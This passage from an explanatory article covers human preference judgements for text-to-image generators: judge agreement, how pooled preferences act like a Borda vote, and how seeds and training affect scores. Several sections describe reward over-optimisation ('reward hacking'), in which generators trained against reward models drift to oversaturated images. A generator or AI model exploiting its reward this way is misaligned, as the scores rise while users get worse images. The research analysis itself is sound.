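| HPDv2 | Ten judges per set of images | Recorded as two-way choices | 61.6–93.1%, depending on the models | 50% | 23–86% |

Kirstain and colleagues describe their reward model, PickScore, as superhuman because it scored 70.5% and the outsiders scored 68.0%. They also point out that the outsiders did not know what the user had in mind. Another reason for caution is that a program can beat a human predictor without understanding any individual better than the human does. In the 72% example, one person matches another 60% of the time, while a program that always gives the majority answer matches 72% of people.

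### Easy pairs raise agreement

The wide range for HPDv2 comes from its design. Each of its 400 test sets contained one image from each of nine generators, and 100 sets also included a real photograph. Judges ranked the images by overall preference and could consider both attractiveness and how well each image matched the prompt. They agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, but only 61.6% when comparing FuseDream with VQGAN+CLIP. Wu, Hao and colleagues observe that judges agreed less when comparing models of similar quality.

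The plain average of agreement over all 45 pairings of image sources is about 78%. But for the six pairings among Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0, CogView2 and DALL·E 2, agreement ranged from 62% to 66% and averaged 65%, almost the same as for ImageReward. Someone who steers a generator by picking among its outputs is also comparing images of similar quality, so 65% is probably a better guide than 78% in that case.

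Agreement also depends on the prompts. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), three judges compared two sets of images for each prompt on a five-point scale. Kappa was 0.57 and 0.58 on two collections of image descriptions, MS-COCO and LN-COCO, but 0.33 on a third, Prompts. The researchers remark that much lower agreement would have made them question whether the image generators differed. Low agreement can therefore come from the images as much as from the judges.

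Some datasets leave out the hard cases. *HPSv3++* (2026) introduces a dataset called HPDv3++, which extends an earlier one, HPDv3, with images from a newer generator, Qwen-Image. Its creators built the preference pairs as follows:

1. Qwen-Image made six images for each of about 185,000 prompts.
2. Judges picked the best and the worst of the six, once for how well the images followed the prompt and once for aesthetic quality.
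3. If the judges could not tell the six apart on one of these qualities, the creators discarded the set for that quality.
4. Otherwise, the best and worst images became a preference pair, and the four in the middle played no part.
5. Two automatic judges, a language model that accepts images and the older reward model HPSv3, checked each pair. The creators removed the pair if both disagreed with the human choice.

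The third step removes sets like the near-identical lighthouses, where judges have no preference. *HPSv3++* does not report how many such sets were discarded or how much judges agreed with each other. If each prompt yielded at most one pair per quality, the initial totals of 164,000 aesthetic pairs and 145,000 prompt-following pairs would mean that about 11% of prompts produced no aesthetic pair and about 22% produced no prompt-following pair. But some of those prompts dropped out because they were incomplete or contradictory.

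The fourth step can raise agreement in a less obvious way, through the choice of pairs alone. Suppose the scores of images for one prompt follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of one. Two random images then differ by about 1.13 on average, and the best and worst of six by about 2.53. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1.13 gives the better image a 76% chance of winning, and a gap of 2.53 gives it 93%. Two judges who chose independently with these probabilities would agree 63% of the time on the random pair and 86% on the best and worst. This is an idealised case, since real judges also make mistakes when they pick the best and worst.

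After the automatic check and the removal of duplicates and faulty prompts, 117,000 aesthetic pairs and 95,000 prompt-following pairs remained, 29% and 34% fewer than before. *HPSv3++* calls the check conservative because it keeps any human choice that at least one automatic judge agrees with. But the check cannot distinguish a mistake from an unusual taste. If a human judge firmly prefers muted colours and both automatic judges prefer bright ones, the check discards her choice.

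The test pairs went through the same process. The new reward model predicted 79.1% of the aesthetic choices and 88.1% of the prompt-following choices in the test set, but these results are not comparable with the 65% on ImageReward, where nobody had removed choices that automatic judges disputed. Clear cases may well be more useful for training than close ones, but this process tends to leave out the kind of choice a user faces when picking from four similar lighthouse images.

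### Matching the task to the quality

Judges may also disagree because the form of the question does not suit what they are judging. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had the same six judges assess images in several ways. Each test used 30 prompts and three image generators. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

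| Quality | Task | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Visual faults | Rate the image from 1 to 5 | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) |
| Visual faults | Mark the faulty areas with a brush | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) |
| Written text in the image | Answer yes or no | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) |
| Written text in the image | Use a rating scale | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) |
| Written text in the image | Check each word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) |
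| Landmarks, styles and named things | Answer yes, no or unsure | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Answer after seeing three reference images | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Rate the similarity to the reference images | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) |

The change is clearest for visual faults. A sixth finger is in a definite part of the image, so judges can mark it without deciding how much it should lower the whole picture's score. With text, a judge who can only answer yes or no about a long sign with one misspelt letter must choose between two poor descriptions. Checking each word avoids this. For landmarks and styles, judges mainly lacked knowledge. They answered "unsure" 63% of the time without reference images and 2.5% of the time with them.

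Eldesokey and colleagues also counted extreme disagreements, where the highest and lowest scores for an image differed by at least 40% of the scale. This happened for 62.2% of the images with ratings and for none with the brush. But the brush score is the share of the picture that a judge marks, so two judges' marked areas would have to differ by at least 40% of the picture to count. In a later evaluation of four generators, the average marked area was below 1% for each. The rise in alpha is therefore better evidence for the brush than the disappearance of extreme disagreements. All six judges had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, and people without that training may agree less about what counts as a fault.

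Eldesokey and colleagues used an ordinary rating scale for aesthetic quality and did not compare it with another task. A better-suited task is not obvious, because a dull composition may have no faulty area to mark. Comparing images in pairs may help, as it did for the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. But a better task can only remove disagreement that the task created, so two people who want different lighthouses will still disagree.

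### Shared and private taste

Psychologists have tried to measure how much of this remaining disagreement is personal taste. A rating can reflect how much people in general like the image, how much this particular judge likes it beyond that, and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Call the variances of these three parts S, P and E, for shared taste, private taste and error. Some judges also give high marks to everything, but that doesn't affect which image they prefer. Then

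correlation between two judges = S/(S + P + E)

correlation between a judge's first and second ratings = (S + P)/(S + P + E)

If shared taste (S) accounts for 0.4 of the variance in ratings, private taste (P) for 0.4, and error (E) for 0.2, two judges' ratings correlate at 0.4, while one judge's repeated ratings of the same images correlate at 0.8. If each judge rated the images only once, researchers could not separate private taste from error, and both would look like error.

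Johannes Hönekopp's *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2006) applied this idea to faces by having people rate the same faces twice. Across three experiments, private taste had about as much influence as shared taste. Hönekopp argued that earlier researchers had overestimated how much taste people share because they misread a different coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of an average over many judges. In the example above, the average of 20 judges would have a reliability of 0.93, even though half of each judge's stable taste is private.

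How much people agree depends on what they are looking at. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains Than for Artifacts of Human Culture*, found that people's tastes overlapped more for faces and natural landscapes than for architecture and artworks. If generated images follow the same pattern, a crowd's choices would give a clearer direction for realistic landscapes than for paintings. But generated images also contain mistakes such as extra fingers, which most people probably dislike, so agreement may fall as a generator improves and makes fewer obvious errors.

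Making the same split for generated images would require showing judges the same pairs twice. None of the papers behind ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and HPDv3++ appears to report how often judges repeat their own choices. In Pick-a-Pic, a new image replaces the rejected one after each choice, so judges do not normally see the same pair again. For HPDv2, inspectors checked at least 10% of the tasks by comparing a judge's top choice with their own, which tests agreement with the inspector. The repeat ratings described earlier came from one person, who rated how well images represented their subjects.

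This gap matters because the published agreement figures fit very different explanations. If everyone had the same taste but made mistakes on 22% of their choices, two judges would agree about 66% of the time, close to the rate for ImageReward. Judges who made no mistakes but had different tastes could produce the same rate. Personal steering would work far better if the disagreement came from taste than if it came from mistakes.

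Pick-a-Pic records which choices came from the same user, which allows an indirect test of whether people are consistent. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes the 631 users with the most preference pairs, sets aside 50 pairs from each for testing and trains a personal reward model on each user's remaining pairs. If a personal model predicts a user's test choices better than a model trained on everyone's choices, that user must have some stable taste of their own. If it does no better, the user may be inconsistent, may share the majority's taste or may have made too few choices for the model to learn from.

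## What does a model learn from judges with different standards?

Most developers train one reward model, or one generator, on everyone's pooled choices rather than a separate model for each user. Each training example records two images and which one won, but not the judge's tastes, such as whether they love or hate bright colours. For small groups of judges, we can calculate the exact result of this training from the Bradley–Terry model and the formula for the ideal tuned generator.

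### Three small groups of judges

Suppose 60% of judges always prefer a vivid lighthouse to a muted one, and the other 40% always prefer the muted one. In the pooled data, the vivid image wins 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces this rate if the vivid image's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the base model makes both kinds equally often, the ideal tuned generator makes exp(0.405/β) vivid lighthouses for every muted one.

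| β | Vivid | Muted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With β = 1, the mix of images the generator produces happens to match the split among the judges. As the penalty weakens, nearly all the output comes to follow the preference of a modest majority. The reward model has correctly learned that a random judge is somewhat more likely to prefer vivid images, but maximising its score makes the generator produce vivid images almost always. Diffusion-DPO has the same optimum in theory, so leaving out the reward model doesn't help.

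Retraining on favourites can be gentler, depending on how many images each judge chooses from. Suppose the generator reproduces its training data perfectly in every round. If judges choose between two images, 60% of the picks are vivid when the two differ, and when they match, the judge has to pick the style they share. The vivid share rises each round until muted lighthouses disappear. If judges choose among four, those who like muted images usually find one, and the vivid share v settles at about 68%, where v = 0.6(1 − (1 − v)⁴) + 0.4v⁴.

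Now suppose the judges split evenly. The vivid image wins half of its comparisons, so the score gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and exp(0/β) = 1 for any β. The model therefore keeps the base model's balance between vivid and muted images, even though every judge has a firm preference.

In the third case, three equal groups rank three lighthouses, A, B and C. The first group's order is ABC, the second's is BCA and the third's is CAB. Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The judge who weighed light, hands and composition produced the same cycle by herself, but here it arises between people who are each consistent. By symmetry, the three fitted scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for pairs that split 67 to 33, and training on these scores doesn't change the generator.

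That outcome depends on judges seeing all three pairs equally often. If nobody compares C with A, the data show only that A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one. The fitted scores then drop by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 from A to B and again from B to C. With β = 0.1, the generator produces A about a thousand times as often as B and a million times as often as C, although two thirds of the judges prefer C to A.

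### Pooling as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found the general rule behind these cases. They call anything that affects a choice without appearing in the model's input "hidden context". The judge's identity is one example. Others are her reading of a vague question, the quality she happened to attend to, and plain error. They prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, which they define for an image a as

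B(a) = average over all images b of the probability that a judge prefers a to b

The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. The result holds because, at the best fit, each image's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Otherwise, a small change in the image's score would improve the predictions. An image with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against any opponent, so the scores put the images in the same order as their average win rates.

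The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set, and a scoring function that can give every image any value. It adds a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. Real image datasets fall well short of these assumptions. Neither Pick-a-Pic nor HPDv3++ draws its pairs uniformly at random. Judges also compare images for the same prompt, so each prompt is in effect a separate election with very few votes. A neural network fills the gaps by generalizing from other prompts. The Borda count therefore describes what pooling tends to do, but a particular reward model may depart from it.

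As a result, judges' second choices affect the scores, and an image that nobody ranks first can change which image wins. Suppose 60% of judges rank a vivid lighthouse first, one in natural colours second and a grey one last, while 40% rank natural first, grey second and vivid last. Against the other two images, vivid wins 60% of its comparisons on average, natural 70% and grey 20%. The natural image gets the highest score, although most judges prefer the vivid one. Its lead over the vivid image is about 0.31, so with β = 0.1 the generator makes natural lighthouses about 21 times as often as vivid ones. Without the grey image, as in the first case, it makes 98 vivid lighthouses for every 2 natural ones.

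A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a judge prefers one image to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an image's Borda count is also the average of its percentiles in each judge's own ranking. If 60% of judges like vivid images slightly more and 40% find them unbearable, vivid images still win a straight comparison. In the paper's example, most customers of a chatbot for college applicants come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so pooled feedback removes information that a minority badly needs. The researchers also prove that no deterministic method can always recover people's average liking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

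In an experiment on text, researchers used two sets of human judgements comparing a chatbot's responses, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each set and on both together, then tested them on pairs in which one response was safe and the other had given in to a prompt designed to elicit harmful content. The model trained on harmlessness preferred the harmful response for 4% of prompts, the one trained on helpfulness for 52%, and the combined one for 25%. Judges who interpret "which is better?" in two different ways would create the same kind of mixture without anyone knowing. The researchers could detect the mixture in their own data with a reward model that estimates a spread of scores for each response. Differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores in the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% in the separate sets.

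### Which features survive the pooling?

Suppose half the judges love symmetrical compositions, half dislike them just as strongly, and nearly all like a little extra colour. Over many pairs, symmetry helps an image as often as it hurts, while extra colour helps whenever the decision is close. The pooled score therefore rewards colour and ignores symmetry, even if every judge cares more about symmetry. A vague question should strengthen this effect, because judges then apply more personal standards that cancel out. On this argument, training under an unclear criterion should favour features that anybody notices and many standards share, such as saturation, smoothness or contrast.

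Evidence from faces supports the argument. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces by either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference", and to rate how attractive they found each face. The researchers told participants that all the faces were generated, but two in each set were real photographs, which should have been about equally faithful. Under both instructions, participants tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other. The tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028, one-sided). The same people gave the rankings and the ratings, so how much they liked a picture may also have influenced how attractive they rated the face.

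Mannering and colleagues then edited one of 40 facial attributes at a time in 100 images and scored the results with existing reward models. In four of the five models trained on human preferences, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its instructions to judges put the least emphasis on personal taste. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for two control scorers. Fine-tuning generators against HPSv2.1 and PickScore made faces progressively more attractive, younger and more female. These results fit the argument well, because attractiveness is obvious at a glance and people's tastes in faces overlap more than their tastes in art. The comparison with ImageReward is suggestive at best, since that model differs from the others in more than its instructions.

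Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro against different rewards. Training against HPS, a reward model that had learned from people's preferences, led to vivid, oversaturated images, while training against an object detector led to simple scenes centred on the objects. The oversaturated colours therefore came from the reward rather than from training in general.

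But an unclear question can't by itself explain the saturation. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which studied tools that fill in missing parts of images, reports that HPSv2 favoured bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore favoured dim light, few details and muted colours, even though both had learned from judges with loosely defined criteria. Some of the bias may come from the reward model's design. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compares two reward models trained on the same preference data and finds that they pushed a generator in different directions, probably because of their architecture and earlier training.

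The evidence for smoothness is limited. Developers often use a scorer called LAION Aesthetics to select training images. A blog post, *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), quotes the developer Krea as finding that this scorer favours women, blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures. However, *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening among the effects of training against PickScore or HPS.

A reward model can also miss a feature that nearly everyone cares about. Hong and colleagues made 202 pairs in which one image was clean and the other had a structural fault, such as duplicated limbs or a bent tennis racket. HPS scored the clean image higher 53% of the time, which is close to chance. ImageReward did so 68% of the time, and an aesthetic scorer only 42%. Most people presumably dislike duplicated limbs, so agreement between judges is not enough. The reward model also has to detect the feature,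 and it can probably detect colour, which fills the whole picture, more easily than a fault in one small area. Pooling seems to favour features that most judges care about and that the particular reward model can easily detect. Saturation is only sometimes one of them.

### When the score rises and the images get worse

In the 60/40 example, most judges would still be happy with a generator that made only vivid lighthouses. Reward over-optimisation, often called reward hacking, is a different failure, because even people who like vivid images dislike the result. It can begin with the reward model correctly learning that judges often prefer moderately vivid lighthouses to muted ones. Nobody compares the moderately vivid lighthouses with neon ones, because the base model rarely makes neon ones, so the reward model has to extrapolate its scores for them. If those scores keep rising with vividness,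 training will push the generator to make neon lighthouses.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The generator makes eight images for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the images with above-average scores more likely. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the score kept rising while the images became heavily oversaturated, and their quality began to collapse at around step 160. With UnifiedReward instead, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

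Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the way GRPO turns scores into a training signal:

signal for an image = (its score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four similar images of a lighthouse score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their training signals are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 would produce the same signals, although the gaps between them are 50 times as large. When similar images have nearly equal scores, a quirk of the reward model can therefore affect training as strongly as a real difference in quality. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage". HPSv2 gave the images in a group more similar scores than UnifiedReward did, and images from the generator trained with HPSv2 deteriorated earlier, as this explanation predicts.

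Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, uses a model to compare every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. With eight images per prompt, this raised the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step. The images no longer became oversaturated or dark during long training. On a test of how well images follow prompts, the base model scored 61.3, the model trained on UnifiedReward's scores got 63.6, and the Pref-GRPO model got 69.5.

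Pref-GRPO also changed the reward model, so Wang and colleagues ran a control that kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates. This greatly reduced the dark drift, which supports their claim that relative comparison stabilises training. But the test score rose only to 64.3, so most of the gain in following prompts came from the new reward model.

The explanation is also incomplete. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO divides these by their standard deviation too, so the signals are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however similar the images are. Win rates therefore don't stop near-ties from producing large signals, but they may help by limiting the effect of outliers. If one of eight images scores far above seven that barely differ, its signal is about 2.6 with scores and 1.5 with win rates.

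It is also unclear how much people would prefer the results, since only automatic scorers measured image quality. Pref-GRPO scored highest, but the HPSv2-trained model also scored above the base model (22.62 versus 22.42 on PickScore, for example), even though its images were oversaturated. Human judges only helped check the automatic test of how well images follow prompts.

The experiment also didn't include judges with different standards. Wang and colleagues did reverse 10% of the comparisons at random, which lowered the test score only from 69.5 to 67.9. But this kind of random reversal only shrinks a 60% majority to 58%, whereas opposing tastes can remove the majority altogether. Win rates also can't correct a consistent bias. If the comparing model always prefers the more vivid of two images, the more vivid one will keep winning however vivid the whole group has become.

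Keeping the generator close to the base model is an older remedy. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes versions of the generator SDXL with β at 250, 500 and 750 as severely, moderately and mildly over-optimised, with large changes in contrast, vibrancy and colour. (These values are on a different scale from those in the lighthouse example.) In *GARDO* (2025), a stronger penalty reduced over-optimisation effectively but made learning much slower. Combining rewards helps only partly. When Hong and colleagues added the object detector to HPS, training became more stable, but the images were still oversaturated.

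Researchers still disagree about what causes over-optimisation. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes manifold drift as another cause, but its only human evaluator was one of its own authors, who compared images for 30 prompts. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares methods only at equal reward, because over-optimisation gets worse as training continues. Over-optimisation is not inevitable, though. In a blind comparison for *Z-Reward* (2026), professional judges on balance preferred images made after reward training to those made before it. That reward covered named qualities such as realism and matching the prompt.

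### Is the average what a general-purpose product needs?

A developer could reply that they don't know who is using a general-purpose product and it has to show something, so it should show what most people like. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this some support by proving that pooled scores rank images by average liking if people's departures from the average are independent from image to image and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. Roughly, the condition is that people share a taste and vary randomly around it. Judgements about obvious faults may come close to meeting this condition, but judgements about vividness don't if the same 40% of people dislike every vivid image.

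The answer also depends on how many images the product shows. In the earlier example, 60% of users prefer vivid lighthouses and 40% prefer muted ones. If each user sees a single image, a generator that makes 98% vivid images gives 60% of users the style they prefer, while one that matches the 60/40 split does so for only 52%. If each user sees four images and needs to like just one, the mixed generator satisfies 93% of users and the nearly uniform one 63%. Showing four images therefore helps much less if training makes them all alike.

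An average default is also easier to defend when users can override it, but they can't always do so. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that generators trained towards a general idea of beauty often returned conventionally attractive images when the prompt asked for ugly or low-quality ones. Reward models gave the ugly or low-quality images low scores even when they matched the prompt perfectly. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1. Average attractiveness, rated automatically from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

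Some developers now reject the average as a goal. According to a summary of Krea's work, *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), mixing different tastes gives bland compromises with simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures. A compromise can win, as in the example of the natural-coloured lighthouse, but only if most people rank it fairly high. In the plain 60/40 case, the majority's favourite wins. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announces a model that the company and Krea gave an "opinionated" style to avoid an oversaturated "AI look".

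Krea has since aimed for variety. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues argue that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default styles, partly because automatic quality filters discard images that are blurred on purpose. They report that Krea 2 is among the top ten on a public leaderboard, which suggests that a generator can offer variety and still be competitive, although these are a developer's claims about its own product. Other approaches change what the model learns from. Adaptive-DPO treats minority choices differently, some methods align the generator using real photographs, and others fit a model to one person or one stated criterion.

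## How much do the images vary without any feedback?

A generator's pictures differ from one another even when nobody judges them, mostly because of the sampling seed, the prompt and the training seed. The prompt affects not only what a picture shows but also how well the generator tends to draw it. As a rough model, the score that an image gets from a judge or a reward model is

score = average for this trained model + effect of the prompt + effect of the starting noise

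The effect of the noise differs from image to image, so averaging over many images mostly cancels it out. Accidents of training change the first term, which all the model's images share, so generating more images from the same model does not remove that change.

### Changing the noise or the prompt

*Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) found, using 1,000 pairs, that changing the seed altered the image more than changing one stylistic term in the prompt. But a different image isn't necessarily a better one, so researchers also need a measure of quality.

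For whole sets of images, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A program passes each image through Inception-V3, a network that recognises objects, and records the network's internal description of it as a list of numbers. The program does this for the generated images and for a set of real ones, then fits a Gaussian distribution to each. FID is the distance between the two distributions:

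FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average descriptions, and C₁ and C₂ measure how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A lower FID means the generated set is closer to the real one. A single image has no FID, and a set of good images can have a poor FID if its images are too alike.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reported a study of two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo. The researchers ran 22,512 prompts with each of 1,024 seeds on both generators, which gave about 46 million images in total. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the images from the best seed had an FID of 21.60 and those from the worst 31.97. The ranking of the seeds largely held on a second set of prompts. Some seeds tended to give grey images or add a border, whatever the prompt.

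Choosing "golden" seeds brought little practical gain. Drawing from a pool of 65 good seeds instead of at random improved the FID of Stable Diffusion 2.0 only from 19.33 to 19.05. Random seeds also did better than the best single seed, although on different prompts. This is probably because images made from one seed share that seed's traits, and FID penalises the sameness. The ten-point gap therefore overstates how much better one seed's pictures look.

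A later experiment casts more doubt on golden seeds. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts, resetting the seed so that every prompt used the same 20 noises, and scored the images with PickScore. The average score depended heavily on the prompt, and a noise that scored well on one prompt was hardly more likely to score well on another. With only 20 noises, they could easily have missed a weak correlation. This finding and the earlier one can both be true, since a seed's effects may show up over 10,000 prompts and still matter little for any one of them.

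Because the prompt also affects the images, a user who rewords it between rounds can misjudge how much her feedback helped. If she adds "dramatic clouds" to her request for a lighthouse and the images improve, the improvement may come from the new words rather than her clicks.

### Can a program pick good noise in advance?

Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, tried to predict an image's score before generating it. For each of four generators, they collected scores for 5,000 prompts with 20 noises each, then trained small networks to predict the score from the prompt and the noise alone. Given a new prompt, a network ranked 100 noises and the generator used only the top one. The table shows the results for the network design that predicted scores best overall. They trained one version to predict HPSv2 and another to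 predict PickScore, and graded each version's images with the scorer it was trained to predict.

| Generator | HPSv2, ordinary noise | HPSv2, chosen noise | PickScore, ordinary noise | PickScore, chosen noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.2869 | 0.2888 | 21.65 | 21.68 |
| DreamShaper | 0.3461 | 0.3464 | 22.60 | 22.61 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 0.3146 | 0.3162 | 21.81 | 21.88 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.3010 | 0.3049 | 21.80 | 21.80 |

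These gains are tiny for a choice among 100 noises. The networks' predictions correlated with the real scores, at up to 0.73 for DreamShaper and HPSv2. But part of that correlation may come from predicting which prompts are easy, which doesn't help anyone choose between noises for the same prompt.

The scorers also ranked the images differently. Kim and Mills compared SDXL's ordinary images with images from noise chosen to score well on HPSv2, using 100 prompts. The images from chosen noise scored higher on HPSv2 for 58 prompts, on HPSv3 for 61 and on PickScore for 56, but on ImageReward for only 43. They scored higher on all four for 16 prompts. If each comparison were a coin flip, a single scorer's count would usually fall between 40 and 60, so most of these counts are hard to tell from chance.

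In an older experiment with human judges, *Not All Noises Are Created Equally* (Qi, Bai and colleagues, 2024) generated an image from each noise with SDXL-turbo, then ran the process backwards to estimate the original noise. It called a noise stable if the estimate closely matched the original. For each prompt, it compared the images from the most and least stable of 100 noises. People preferred the image from the stable noise about 56–57% of the time, while HPSv2, an automatic scorer, favoured it more often, 65–67% of the time. Stability is only a rough guide to quality, though, and a judge who looked at all 100 images could probably find one much better than the image from the most stable noise.

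The average score in a test can stay almost the same even when individual images differ greatly. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) repeated its tests with ten sampling seeds on three generators. The average HPS scores ranged from about 21 to 30, but the standard deviation of each average across seeds was only 0.02 to 0.11. Comparing images generated with the same seed can remove some of the remaining variation.

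### Do newer generators vary less?

If a generator draws four lighthouses that look almost the same, a judge's pick reveals little about her taste. Several recent papers treat a lack of variety as a problem in current generators. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) proposes a way to get more varied images from FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image and Sana1.5. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) studies fast generators trained to imitate a slower one in fewer steps. In that paper, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew similar couches even when it started from different random noise. Changing its first step raised a measure of variety by 39%.

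Training for a reward can have the same effect. Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* that reinforcement learning makes many seeds lead to the images that scored well, and the generator loses the images those seeds used to produce. In one of their examples, a model trained without a penalty for drifting from the base model drew a purple bear correctly but always in one pale style.

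Quality can nevertheless vary more in a newer model. *TIQA* (2026) scored the written text in images over five seeds per prompt. Seedream 4.5 and Z-Image-Turbo often had high average scores but varied considerably. The older SDXL was consistently worse and varied less, since a generator that nearly always garbles text gets similarly low scores from most seeds. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) reports that choosing seeds still improves scores on Stable Diffusion 3.0 and FLUX.

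There seems to be no direct comparison of overall variety in older and newer generators. The evidence suggests that fast versions and reward training reduce variety, but it doesn't support the claim that newer models generally depend less on the seed.

### Retraining the same model

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much a generator depends on chance in its training. They trained the same network, SiT-B/2, 25 times on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, with a different training seed each time. Each model then generated images with ten sampling seeds, which gave 250 FID scores, each based on 50,000 images.

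FID scores from a single model had a standard deviation of 0.137. The 25 models' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.438, which is 3.2 times as large, and ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. So if a developer trains one model and reports one FID, about 91% of the variance in that score comes from training and 9% from sampling.

Dufour and colleagues then varied one part of the training at a time:

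| What differed between the trained models | Standard deviation of their average FIDs |
|---|---|
| Starting weights, data order and added noise | 0.438 |
| Only the noise added during training | 0.336 |
| Only the starting weights | 0.294 |
| Only the order of the data | 0.221 |
| None of these | 0.047 |

The last row is a control in which Dufour and colleagues trained 24 models with identical seeds, so the models differed only because several graphics cards rounded their sums differently. The final weights typically ended up 5–6% apart, but the average FIDs hardly differed. The spread of 0.438 therefore comes from the random draws in training, not the hardware.

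The noise added during training had the largest effect of the three. Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2026) give independent evidence in *NoiseRater* that this noise matters. They trained a network to rate how useful each noise sample was for training. Compared with generators trained with ordinary random noise, those trained with the network's top-rated noise did better and those trained with its lowest-rated noise did worse.

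Dufour and colleagues tested four model sizes and up to two million training steps, but the standard deviation between models stayed at roughly 1–2% of the average FID. At the largest size, the best seed reached the worst seed's final FID with half as much training. Tuning the guidance separately for every combination of training and sampling seed reduced the ratio between the two sources of variation from 3.2 to 1.87.

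The ratio of 3.2 also depends on the number of images. Suppose the scores of single images have a standard deviation of 1 across sampling seeds, and retraining moves the model's average by 0.1. With four images, luck in sampling moves the average by about 0.5, so the training seed hardly matters. With 100 images, sampling and training each contribute 0.1. With 10,000 images, sampling contributes only 0.01, and almost all the uncertainty comes from training. Luck in sampling is therefore the main concern for a user looking at four lighthouses, but luck in training matters more to a developer comparing two models on a large test.

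The ratio also may not carry over to a generator fine-tuned on human judgements. Dufour and colleagues trained their models from scratch to draw classes of object, not to follow written prompts. Fine-tuning runs all start from the same base model and are usually much shorter, so they have less opportunity to diverge. But a few hundred picks may also have only a small effect, and then even minor chance differences between runs could hide it or be mistaken for it.

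No human judges took part either, and differences that nobody would see can change FID. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier work in which separately trained diffusion models turned the same noise into nearly the same image. Images from two models whose FIDs differ by 0.4 might therefore look identical to a judge. To find out how much luck in training matters to people, researchers would have to fine-tune the same base model several times on the same picks and ask judges to compare the results.

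Rounding can affect individual images more than it affected the average FIDs. Conde and colleagues found small batch effects for SDXL, but for Janus-Pro the structural similarity (where 1 means identical) between the two versions of an image fell to 0.261 in one setting.

### The best image improves without any learning

Suppose the quality of a generator's lighthouses follows a normal curve and the generator never changes. A user sees four new images in each of five rounds and remembers her favourite. The best of n images is below level x only if all n are, so the probability is F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that one image is below x. The table gives the average quality of the best image, calculated from this formula, in standard deviations above the generator's mean.

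| Round | Images seen so far | Best so far | Best of the newest four | Average of the newest four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
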